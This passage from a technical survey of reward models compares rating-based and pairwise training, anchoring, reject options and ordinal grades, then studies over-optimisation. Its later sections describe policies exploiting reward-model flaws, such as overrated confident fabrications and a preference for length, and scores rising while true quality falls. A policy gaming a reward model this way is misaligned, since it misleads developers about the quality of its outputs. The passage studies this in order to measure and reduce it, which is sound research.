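The correct target raised the mean rating of the selection by 0.118 points over no target, with an interval from 0.072 to 0.160. Random selection would give a mean rating of 2.85, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.81, so the correct target raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 39 to 52 percent. Shuffled targets did not help, so the gain came from the information in the ratings, not the extra loss term.

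The model with no target had the highest pairwise accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have missed the model that was best at selection. The same happened with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, where the correct target gained 0.095 points. But the test ratings came from the same dataset as the training ratings, so some of the gain may reflect habits particular to HelpSteer's raters.

In a second experiment, which included Bradley–Terry training, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models of the same size on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose responses also have ratings. They tested the models on the pool of 378 HelpSteer prompts.

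| Training | Mean rating of selection | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, correct mean | 3.22 | 68.1 percent |
| Ratings, no target for the mean | 3.16 | 65.0 percent |
| Ratings, shuffled mean | 3.14 | 66.4 percent |
| Bradley–Terry, with rating gap as a required margin | 3.07 | 66.8 percent |
| Bradley–Terry | 3.04 | 66.8 percent |

Training on ratings with the correct mean beat Bradley–Terry training by 0.180 points (interval 0.124 to 0.244). When the two models were used only to pick the best of four responses to one prompt, the difference was 0.016 points, which could be chance. Ratings therefore helped mostly with comparing responses to different prompts.

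The target for the mean can account for only a third of the 0.180-point gain. The model trained without that target still beat the Bradley–Terry model by 0.120 points, although neither had any information about a prompt's average quality. Information about the size of the rating gaps explains little of this advantage, because adding the gaps to the Bradley–Terry loss gained only 0.03 points. One possible reason is that a squared loss stops enlarging a margin once it matches the rating gap, while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps enlarging margins and may disturb the offsets. Training with the two losses also used different learning rates and numbers of epochs, so the experiment cannot identify the cause.

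### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Training on ratings does not necessarily make a reward model worse at ordering responses to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on ratings with training on pairwise preferences, using both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

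| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 percent |
| Bradley–Terry, direction only | 91.5 percent |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 percent |
| Ratings first, then Bradley–Terry with strength | 93.7 percent |

In the third row, a pair marked "much better" counts three times as much as one marked "slightly better". Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. RewardBench only compares responses to the same prompt, so the near tie between ratings and preferences is about how well they order those responses. It doesn't test whether scores have the same zero point across prompts.

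The rating-trained model's scores typically stayed between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). The researchers' best model, in the last row of the table, reached 94.1 percent accuracy, but its scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65. The researchers had made it by moving the model's weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage of training. The first stage had taught the model the 0-to-4 scale, and the later steps, which did not require scores to stay on that scale, moved them off it. A developer who wants both that accuracy and scores tied to the rating scale would presumably have to keep the ratings in the loss throughout training.

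Wang and colleagues recommend rating-trained models for filtering by a fixed threshold, and pair-trained models only for choosing among responses to the same prompt. This seems too strict for selecting from a pool of responses to different prompts. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests of existing reward models, the three trained on pairs did this almost as well as the three trained on ratings. The advice is more convincing for fixed thresholds, but rating-trained models can fail there too. Five models had HelpSteer cut-offs that accepted far too many HelpSteer2 responses, and at least two of them had learned from ratings.

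### Raters who use different standards

Raters score responses against a standard they keep in mind, and these standards differ between people and drift over time. Suppose one rater scores every response a point higher than another rater does. If the same rater scores both responses to a prompt, the extra point cancels from the difference between the scores, just as a prompt offset does, but it remains in the prompt's mean. An anchor depends on that mean, so inconsistent standards affect the anchor more than they affect the difference.

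Averaging the scores of several raters reduces the effect of differences in leniency, but it requires proportionally more ratings. If raters' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, averaging three raters reduces it to about 0.35 and averaging five to about 0.27. HelpSteer2 used three to five annotators for each task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at 0.48, 0.62 or 0.78, depending on the method, where 1 means no noise.

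Comparisons seem somewhat more consistent than ratings, as earlier research on other tasks also found, but the difference here is modest. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Wang and colleagues report 0.79 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and 0.84 for the preferences. They calculated the preference figure after keeping only the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropping the pairs on which even those differed widely. Before this filtering, agreement on the direction and strength of preference was only 0.49, so a single labeller's comparison is not very reliable either.

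Ratings also miss small differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. This fits a survey-research finding from 2000, cited by Wang and colleagues, that forced rankings separate options more sharply than ratings do. A five-point scale is too coarse to replace comparisons when the responses to a prompt are all fairly good.

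The models trained on shuffled means give some idea of how much a bad anchor can hurt, because their targets were about as wrong as targets can be. In three of the four experiments (two datasets and two model sizes), the responses they selected scored within 0.03 points of those chosen by models with no target. In the fourth, they did worse by 0.10 points. Random errors in the anchor therefore mostly waste the money spent on it. Systematic errors are more worrying. If strict raters were assigned all the programming questions, the model would learn a low offset for code and apply it to every new programming question.

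### An option to reject every response

Some uses need less information than a rating on a scale. For example, a chatbot that should pass a question to a human when it has no good answer only has to distinguish acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) collect this information by letting labellers choose response A, response B or neither. HelpSteer2 annotators had a similar option for pairs in which neither response was valid, but Wang and colleagues excluded those judgments from training.

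The method uses a discrete-choice model from economics. It assumes that each response has a true utility for its prompt, that rejecting everything also has a utility, and that a labeller perceives each of these with some random noise and picks the highest. Rho and Lee define the score R of a response as its utility minus the utility of rejecting everything. With a suitable noise distribution, the probabilities are

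P(choose response i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ))

where the 1 is exp(0), because rejection has a score of zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of whatever the labeller chose.

If two responses score 1.0 and −0.5, the model predicts that 63 percent of labellers will choose the first, 14 percent will choose the second and 23 percent will reject both. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged, but the predicted share of labellers who reject both falls to 0.2 percent. If more labellers than that reject both, the shift fits the labels poorly, so the loss now determines the offset of each prompt's scores. A score of zero means that labellers are as likely to reject the response as to accept it.

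This zero depends on the prompt. People may reject an answer to a factual question for one wrong date but accept a poem with several weak lines. Two responses that score zero are equally close to the standards for their own prompts, but one may still be better than the other. A zero of this kind works well for accepting or rejecting responses but less well for selecting from responses pooled across prompts, because the scores also reflect how demanding people are about each prompt.

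The formula is known to handle similar responses poorly. If one response scores zero, the formula predicts that half of labellers will reject it. If a near copy with the same score is added, the formula predicts that only a third will reject both, although anyone who dislikes the first will also dislike its copy. Rho and Lee consider the approximation tolerable for responses to a single prompt.

They also warn against rebalancing the data. Suppose labellers choose each response 45 percent of the time and reject both 10 percent of the time. Resampling the data to make the three outcomes equally common would lower every score by ln 4.5, or 1.50. A response that 73 percent of people would accept on its own would then score −0.5 instead of its true 1.0, and a filter set at zero would discard it.

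Rho and Lee tested the method on a small task in which a language model continues film reviews and a sentiment classifier stands in for the labeller. A continuation counts as acceptable if the classifier puts the probability that it is positive above 50%. The system accepted 104 bad continuations when it generated one per prompt, and 210 when it generated 32 and kept the one with the highest score. The number rose because on hard prompts the highest-scoring continuation is often a bad one that the reward model has scored too highly.

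Their remedy is to raise the cut-off as the number of responses grows. Let F(s) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score below s. The cut-off τ for N responses satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0)

If 90 percent of responses to hard prompts score below zero, the cut-off for 16 responses is the 99.3rd percentile of those scores. The system generates up to two batches of 16 and stops early if a response passes. This reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63 and raised the share of accepted responses that were truly acceptable from 88.0 to 94.3 percent.

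Together, those figures imply that the stricter cut-off reduced the number of good responses accepted from about 1,540 to about 1,040. (They also imply nearly 2,000 test prompts, although the paper gives 1,000.) The baseline already used a zero learned from rejections, so the improvement shows the effect of a stricter cut-off on an anchored score, not the effect of adding the anchor to an ordinary reward model. No people took part, and the simulated labeller applied the same standard to every prompt, so the experiment did not test whether the model can learn standards that vary between prompts.

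### Ordered grades

A grade such as "rejected", "corrected" or "satisfied" gives more information than acceptance alone and does not require people to agree on what a score of 3 means. *WildReward* takes its grades from what chatbot users wrote after a response, so it needs no paid annotators. A language model sorted these messages into explicit rejection, correction of an error, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction, numbered 1 to 4. The researchers discarded messages that gave no clear sign.

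The reward model estimates the probability that each response's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of the ordinary classification losses for the three estimates, so training does not assume that the grades are evenly spaced. The score is the expected grade, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8. Calculating the score this way does treat the grades as evenly spaced, since moving from rejection to correction adds as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction.

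These labels cost little but are sparse and noisy. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82 percent expressed no opinion of the response, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. Users also complained about justified refusals. The researchers found and corrected 572 labels from such complaints among roughly 186,000. With the corrections, their smaller model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4 percent of test cases, up from 28.5 percent. But its accuracy fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent in cases where it should have preferred a helpful answer. How readily people complain may also vary by user and task. If people who ask for code complain more readily than people who ask for poems, the model will learn a lower offset for code.

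The model has an expected calibration error of 2.76 percent, compared with 8.81 percent for ArmoRM. Both figures are calculated from rescaled margins between two responses to the same prompt, so they measure the calibration of pairwise probabilities and do not show whether a score of 2.8 means the same thing for every prompt. ArmoRM also learned from ratings, so the comparison is not evidence against training on pairs.

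*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that can learn from both pairs and grades. For each response, the model predicts a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, which it takes from the probabilities that the underlying language model gives to the nine digits. The predicted chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

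P(A beats B) = Σₛ P(A's rating is s) · P(B's rating is below s)

Limiting scores to the range from 1 to 9 does not by itself tie them to an absolute standard. The loss is zero whether the model is certain that the winner scores 9 and the loser 8, or certain that they score 3 and 2. When the model is unsure, training pushes the winner's score towards 9 and the loser's towards 1, even if both responses are poor.

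Additional labels tie the ratings to an absolute standard by marking each response as bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) or good (7 to 9). In the simplest version, the loss counts only the probability that falls in the right ranges. Suppose a good response beats a bad one, and the model gives the good response an 80 percent chance of a rating from 7 to 9 and the bad response a 70 percent chance of a rating from 1 to 3. The probability in the loss is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Ratings of 6 for the good response and 5 for the bad one would not count, even though they are in the right order. The final version counts more combinations of ratings, so that moving the two responses further apart within their ranges still lowers the loss.

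The researchers measured calibration on RewardBench by grouping the ratings into the three tiers and comparing the model's confidence with tier labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

| Model with 32 billion weights | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| Before reward training | 26.72 percent |
| Trained on pairs | 10.62 percent |
| Trained on pairs with tier labels | 5.18 percent |

This measure concerns the quality of single responses, so it tests for an anchor more directly than the measure in *WildReward*, and the two sets of figures are not comparable. It favours the model in the last row because that model learned the boundary between "normal" and "good" from tier labels, which the model trained on pairs did not have.

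The model trained only on pairs placed responses on the absolute scale better than one would expect from its loss alone. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, and the model generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. The language model had probably already learned a suitable meaning for the digits before this training. Training with tier labels moved the good responses to between 7 and 9 and the bad ones to between 1 and 3.

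Tier labels had mixed effects on how well the models ranked responses. For the model with 32 billion weights, accuracy rose from 66.1 to 67.3 percent on a benchmark of verifiable answers but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 percent on RewardBench. The researchers suspect label noise, since an AI system assigned most of the tiers and people made only simple corrections. Not every example needs a tier label. Adding general pairs without tiers to 31,000 role-play examples with tiers raised the average result on a role-play test from 65.4 to 70.2 percent.

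### Comparisons between prompts

Developers can also keep the Bradley–Terry loss and change which responses they pair. If labellers compare response y to prompt x with response y′ to prompt x′, the margin is

[r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x′, y′) + c(x′)]

and the offsets no longer cancel. With enough comparisons to link all the prompts, only one constant remains free for the whole dataset, instead of one for each prompt. The scores then share a zero, though its position is still arbitrary.

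Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing responses to different prompts, but their reason is that the labels should be more accurate. Labellers make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts usually differ more because average response quality also varies between prompts. They prove that labels for these pairs are at least as accurate on average as labels for pairs from the same prompt, under two main conditions. The quality of responses to each prompt must follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with the same shape for every prompt, and labellers' accuracy must rise with the gap in quality, but by less and less as the gap grows.

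In one example, labellers are right about 67.5 percent of the time on pairs of responses to the same prompt. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality varies within a prompt, and both follow normal distributions, labellers are right about 72.5 percent of the time on pairs from different prompts.

Their experiments support the recommendation. With 40,000 training pairs in each case, reward models did better when the two responses in a pair answered different prompts than when they answered the same prompt. Comparing across prompts helped most when the responses to each prompt were close in quality, and did no clear harm when they were far apart.

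However, these experiments used reward models in place of human labellers and tested only choices among responses to one prompt, which do not require a shared zero. A reward model can compare a limerick with an explanation of photosynthesis because it gives each a number, but those numbers may contain arbitrary offsets. A person has to read two prompts as well as two responses, and decide what would make one response better than the other. People might prefer the response to the more interesting prompt, and the reward model would learn that preference as an offset. The algebra shows that comparing responses to different prompts can give scores a shared zero, but experiments with human labellers are needed to show whether that zero is worth having.

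### When an anchor is worth its price

An anchor is of little use to a developer who only chooses among responses to one prompt or uses the scores in reinforcement learning, because an offset shared by all of a prompt's responses cancels out. It is also unclear whether an anchor improves the ranking of responses to the same prompt. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, using the correct target for the mean slightly lowered pairwise accuracy after training on HelpSteer, but raised it after training on the HelpSteer2 pairs. Such a developer would do better to spend the money on more comparisons, or on recording how strongly labellers prefer one response.

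It is less clear whether ratings are worth paying for in pooled selection. With the larger of the two models, correct mean ratings improved selections by 0.06 to 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but nobody has yet shown that such an improvement produces a better language model. Existing reward models already select fairly well, so it makes sense to test several of them on a few hundred rated responses before paying for ratings to train a new one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with nine models. Choosing the model by the quality of its selections instead of its pairwise accuracy gained 0.040 points on new prompts, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.079. This result is fragile, because the gain disappeared when they excluded 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating.

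Another cheap alternative is to ask a strong language model for ratings. Without any training on the task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 selected responses with mean human ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, about as good as those the specialised reward models selected. But each score was the average of ten sampled ratings, which would be expensive to collect for millions of responses.

Anchoring is most clearly worthwhile when a system must be able to reject all its own answers, since comparisons cannot show that the best response is still unacceptable. Giving labellers an option to reject is probably the way to collect that information that takes the least extra work, because they have already read both responses. But when a labeller rejects both, the comparison is lost unless they also say which is less bad. Rho and Lee add that if labellers hardly ever use the option, it provides little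 information, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

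## What happens to the scores when a policy is optimised against them

Optimising a policy against a reward model tests the model on the responses it scores highest, where overrated responses are especially common, whereas held-out pairs test it on responses that were collected beforehand. Best-of-n sampling, for example, generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If two responses are equally good and the reward model overrates one of them, best-of-n keeps the overrated one. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy so that it produces overrated responses more often.

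### A rare error and a large search

Suppose 99 percent of a policy's responses to a question are ordinary, with true quality ranging evenly from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores each of these at its true quality. The other 1 percent are confident fabrications with a quality of 0, which the reward model scores at 12. The reward model puts a pair in the wrong order only when exactly one response is a fabrication, so its pairwise accuracy is 98 percent.

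| Responses generated (n) | Chance of keeping a fabrication | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 5.07 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 2 percent | 6.77 | 6.53 |
| 10 | 10 percent | 9.37 | 8.22 |
| 100 | 63 percent | 11.23 | 3.62 |

At n = 2 the fabrications do almost no harm. At n = 100 the pool usually contains at least one, which is always selected, and the average quality is lower than with no selection. The average score rises as n grows, so a developer who tracked only the score would mistake this over-optimisation for steady improvement. A test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about 20 of these errors, which a developer could easily mistake for label noise.

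### Gold scores and proxy scores

Developers had often seen over-optimisation, but measuring it with human labels would have cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project. This model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

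They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by KL divergence. For best-of-n this is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.19 at n = 2 and 3.6 at n = 100. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the initial rise faster, and a larger β makes the fall earlier and steeper. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000.

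Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could optimise against them for longer before quality fell. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

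Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. To check whether the proxies just needed more training steps, the researchers trained them on the same comparisons four times over. This did not change the gold score, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The benefit therefore came from new comparisons, which a reward model can use to improve its general rule, rather than from fitting the old ones more closely.

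Ordinary noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_noise)

where V_quality and V_noise are the two variances. If these are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. Progress is slower than the scores suggest, but it never reverses. A reversal requires errors concentrated among the highest scores, like the fabrications in the example. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to policies whose responses no longer resemble the reward model's training data, where a shortcut such as length may stop working.

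This suggests collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement learning curve implies that splitting the same total d into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, adds β d ln k to the final gold score.

These experiments measure only how far a proxy's scores differ from the gold model's. If the gold model shares a flaw with its proxies, a policy that exploits the flaw will appear to improve.

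### Later curves

Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, which do not use one. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the same form as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the results do not favour the reinforcement learning formula over the best-of-n one. They suggest that over-optimisation comes from learning preferences from limited data, with or without a separate reward model.

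Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest achievable gain grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion weights and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the best gold score.

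For the smallest proxies, the formula explained 99.2 percent of the variance in peak gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M, 80.3 percent for a curve in √M and 99.0 percent for a curve in ln M. Because the ln M curve fits almost as well, the experiment does not firmly establish the formula's square root for these proxies, though results for the larger ones favoured it. The diminishing returns are much clearer. According to the formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000.

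The theory behind the formula in effect describes a reward model that has memorised its comparisons and learned no general rule. It treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw, so comparisons give no information about responses that nobody compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected quality of the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution grows roughly with √(ln M). In the experiments, however, all the test prompts were new, so a proxy of this kind would have gained nothing. The close fit supports the formula but does not show that this theory explains it.

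Aouad and colleagues also derive a practical rule for how far a policy may move from its starting point. The limit, measured by KL divergence, should grow with ln M. A tighter limit wastes information in the comparisons, and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

### Two reward models with similar accuracy

Hong and colleagues tested whether their sum-to-zero penalty, which reduces the variation in hidden-state norms, also helps in reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a policy with 1.5 billion weights against an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and another against a reward model with the penalty. They used ArmoRM, which had labelled the training pairs for both reward models, as the reference.

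Each policy's score from its own reward model kept rising. The ArmoRM score stopped improving in the second half of training for the policy trained with the ordinary model, but continued to rise for the one trained with the penalised model. Hong and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model's scores were less reliable in the high range, where hidden states tend to be longest.

A second test used reward models with 8 billion weights. The policy trained against the penalised model wrote responses 40 percent shorter, and its win rate rose by 7 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test in which a language model judges responses. The shorter responses suggest that the policy gained less from exploiting a preference for length. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench would not have revealed this advantage, because the penalty hardly changed it. The evidence is limited because it comes from a few training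 runs and relies on automatic judges.

### Offsets cancel, but spacing does not

Hong and colleagues trained their policies with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the mean score of the other responses from each response's score. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 become 1.75, 0.25 and −2.0. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. As in GRPO, an offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out.

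Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method that Gao and colleagues used, instead subtracts a second network's prediction from the score. This removes each prompt's offset only once the second network has learned it.

| Method | Effect of a prompt offset | Effect of doubling every score | Effect of uneven stretching that keeps the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None | None | None |
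| RLOO | None | Weakens any penalty for drift | Changes how strongly training favours each response |
| GRPO | None | None | Changes how strongly training favours each response |
| PPO | None, once the second network has learned it | Weakens any penalty for drift | Changes how strongly training favours each response |

Cubing the three scores keeps their order but changes their spacing. GRPO rescales the scores, turning the original ones into 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30 and the cubed ones into 1.40, −0.54 and −0.86. Training therefore makes the middle response slightly more likely with the original scores and less likely with the cubed ones.

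### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

The spacing between scores also affects how fast a policy learns. Suppose a policy produces three responses equally often, with true qualities of 0, 8 and 10. One reward model scores them at 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01, and gives very high or very low scores only to responses that the policy almost never produces. Another scores them at 0, 10 and 9, which puts the best two in the wrong order.

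The first model is perfectly accurate, but its scores are so close together that each training step barely changes the policy. In the simplest form of policy training, where every response has its own adjustable probability, average quality at first rises 560 times as fast with the second model. With enough training, a policy trained against the first model would reach the response with quality 10, while one trained against the second would settle on the response with quality 8. Developers usually stop long before that, partly to avoid over-optimisation.

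Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this result. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. Their first theorem concerns the time training takes to raise the policy's average reward, whether true or predicted, by a fixed amount. This time is at least a constant multiplied by

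(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The gradient, which tells training how to change the policy, shrinks as the variance falls. The proof also shows that the gradient cannot recover quickly once training is under way.

Their second theorem is that, for any starting policy, training against some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise true reward, while training against some almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The third is that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because a model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. The second and third theorems assume the simplified policy from the example, and all three assume exact gradients, which developers can only estimate from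 samples.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained a policy with 2.8 billion weights using RLOO. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs written by the policy and pairs from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. They put all the models on a common overall scale before comparing variances. The table shows three of the five trained models.

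| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 percent | 63.0 percent |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 percent | 75.8 percent |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7 percent | 76.2 percent |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
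| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Training a policy against the squeezed model raised true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models raised true reward more than ArmoRM did, although ArmoRM was the measure of true reward. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the trained models than under ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

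After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated with the gain at −0.28, but the comparison covered only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so this does not mean that accuracy does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a separate test with publicly available reward models, training against the one with the highest variance increased that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to increase true reward as much as the others did.

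Multiplying every score by a constant does not reliably fix the problems caused by low variance. Gradients estimated from a few samples are noisy. When the variance is low, the noise may be larger than the signal, and multiplying the scores enlarges both. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it did not change the pattern. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should undo a uniform compression of the scores within a prompt but also turns trivial differences into large ones. For example, it treats scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 exactly like scores of 1, 2 and 3.

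Some errors in the scores can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can become more likely to produce responses with mediocre scores early in training, which can delay its improvement for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that scores mediocre responses too low can prevent this delay. Errors on responses that the policy hardly ever produces may have almost no effect. The harm from an error therefore depends on the policy as well as the size of the error, and a fixed set of test pairs contains no information about the policy.

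### What a benchmark score predicts

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, even though reinforcement learning with it can be slow. Benchmark accuracy should therefore predict best-of-n results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results, and Malik and colleagues found this with RewardBench 2.

In a best-of-n experiment, 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses to every prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it chose. Sixteen responses is a fairly small search, so the result may not hold at n = 1,000, where rare scoring errors matter more.

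In their reinforcement learning experiments, Malik and colleagues trained the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. On nine tests, the starting policy averaged 54.1, and the policies trained with those reward models came close to the 60.3 of a model trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any decline later in training.

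Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu series. Both derive from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Results also fell, though by less, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Weakening the penalty for drift did not eliminate the difference.

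The cause is unclear. A reward model from another lineage might give the policy's responses nearly equal scores, as in Razin and colleagues' third theorem, or it might rank them less accurately. Measuring reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses would help distinguish these explanations. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

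### When order is enough

Sriraman and Block judge a reward model by ε, the share of typical pairs that it puts in the wrong order (a tie on one side counts as half an error). They compare best-of-n with any other policy one might hope to match, and prove that its win rate falls short by at most a constant times

n · ε · ln(1/ε) + (a search term)

The search term measures how often the other policy produces responses that n attempts would probably miss, and it shrinks as n grows. The first term grows with n because best-of-n can make any response, including an overrated one, up to n times as common. Best-of-n is optimal at the n that balances the two terms.

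In the example with fabrications, ε is about 0.02, so n · ε is about 0.04 at n = 2 and about 2 at n = 100. A win rate cannot fall short by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at n = 100.

Sriraman and Block also propose a rule that does not get worse as n grows. It picks at random from a fixed top share of the responses instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If that share is the top tenth, fabrications make up a tenth of it, so the rule picks a fabrication about 10 percent of the time, whatever n is. The average quality approaches 8.6, slightly above the 8.2 that best-of-n reaches at n = 10, but the developer still has to choose the share.

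These results depend only on how the scores order the responses within each prompt. But ε is an average over typical pairs, so a reward model with a low ε can still misorder the few responses at the top, which matter most when n is large.

Win rates also count a narrow loss and a severe one equally. If each fabrication had a quality of −1,000 instead of 0, it would lose the same comparisons, so no win rate would change. But average quality would fall from −5 with a single response to −13 with the better-scoring of two, so even the smallest search would be harmful.
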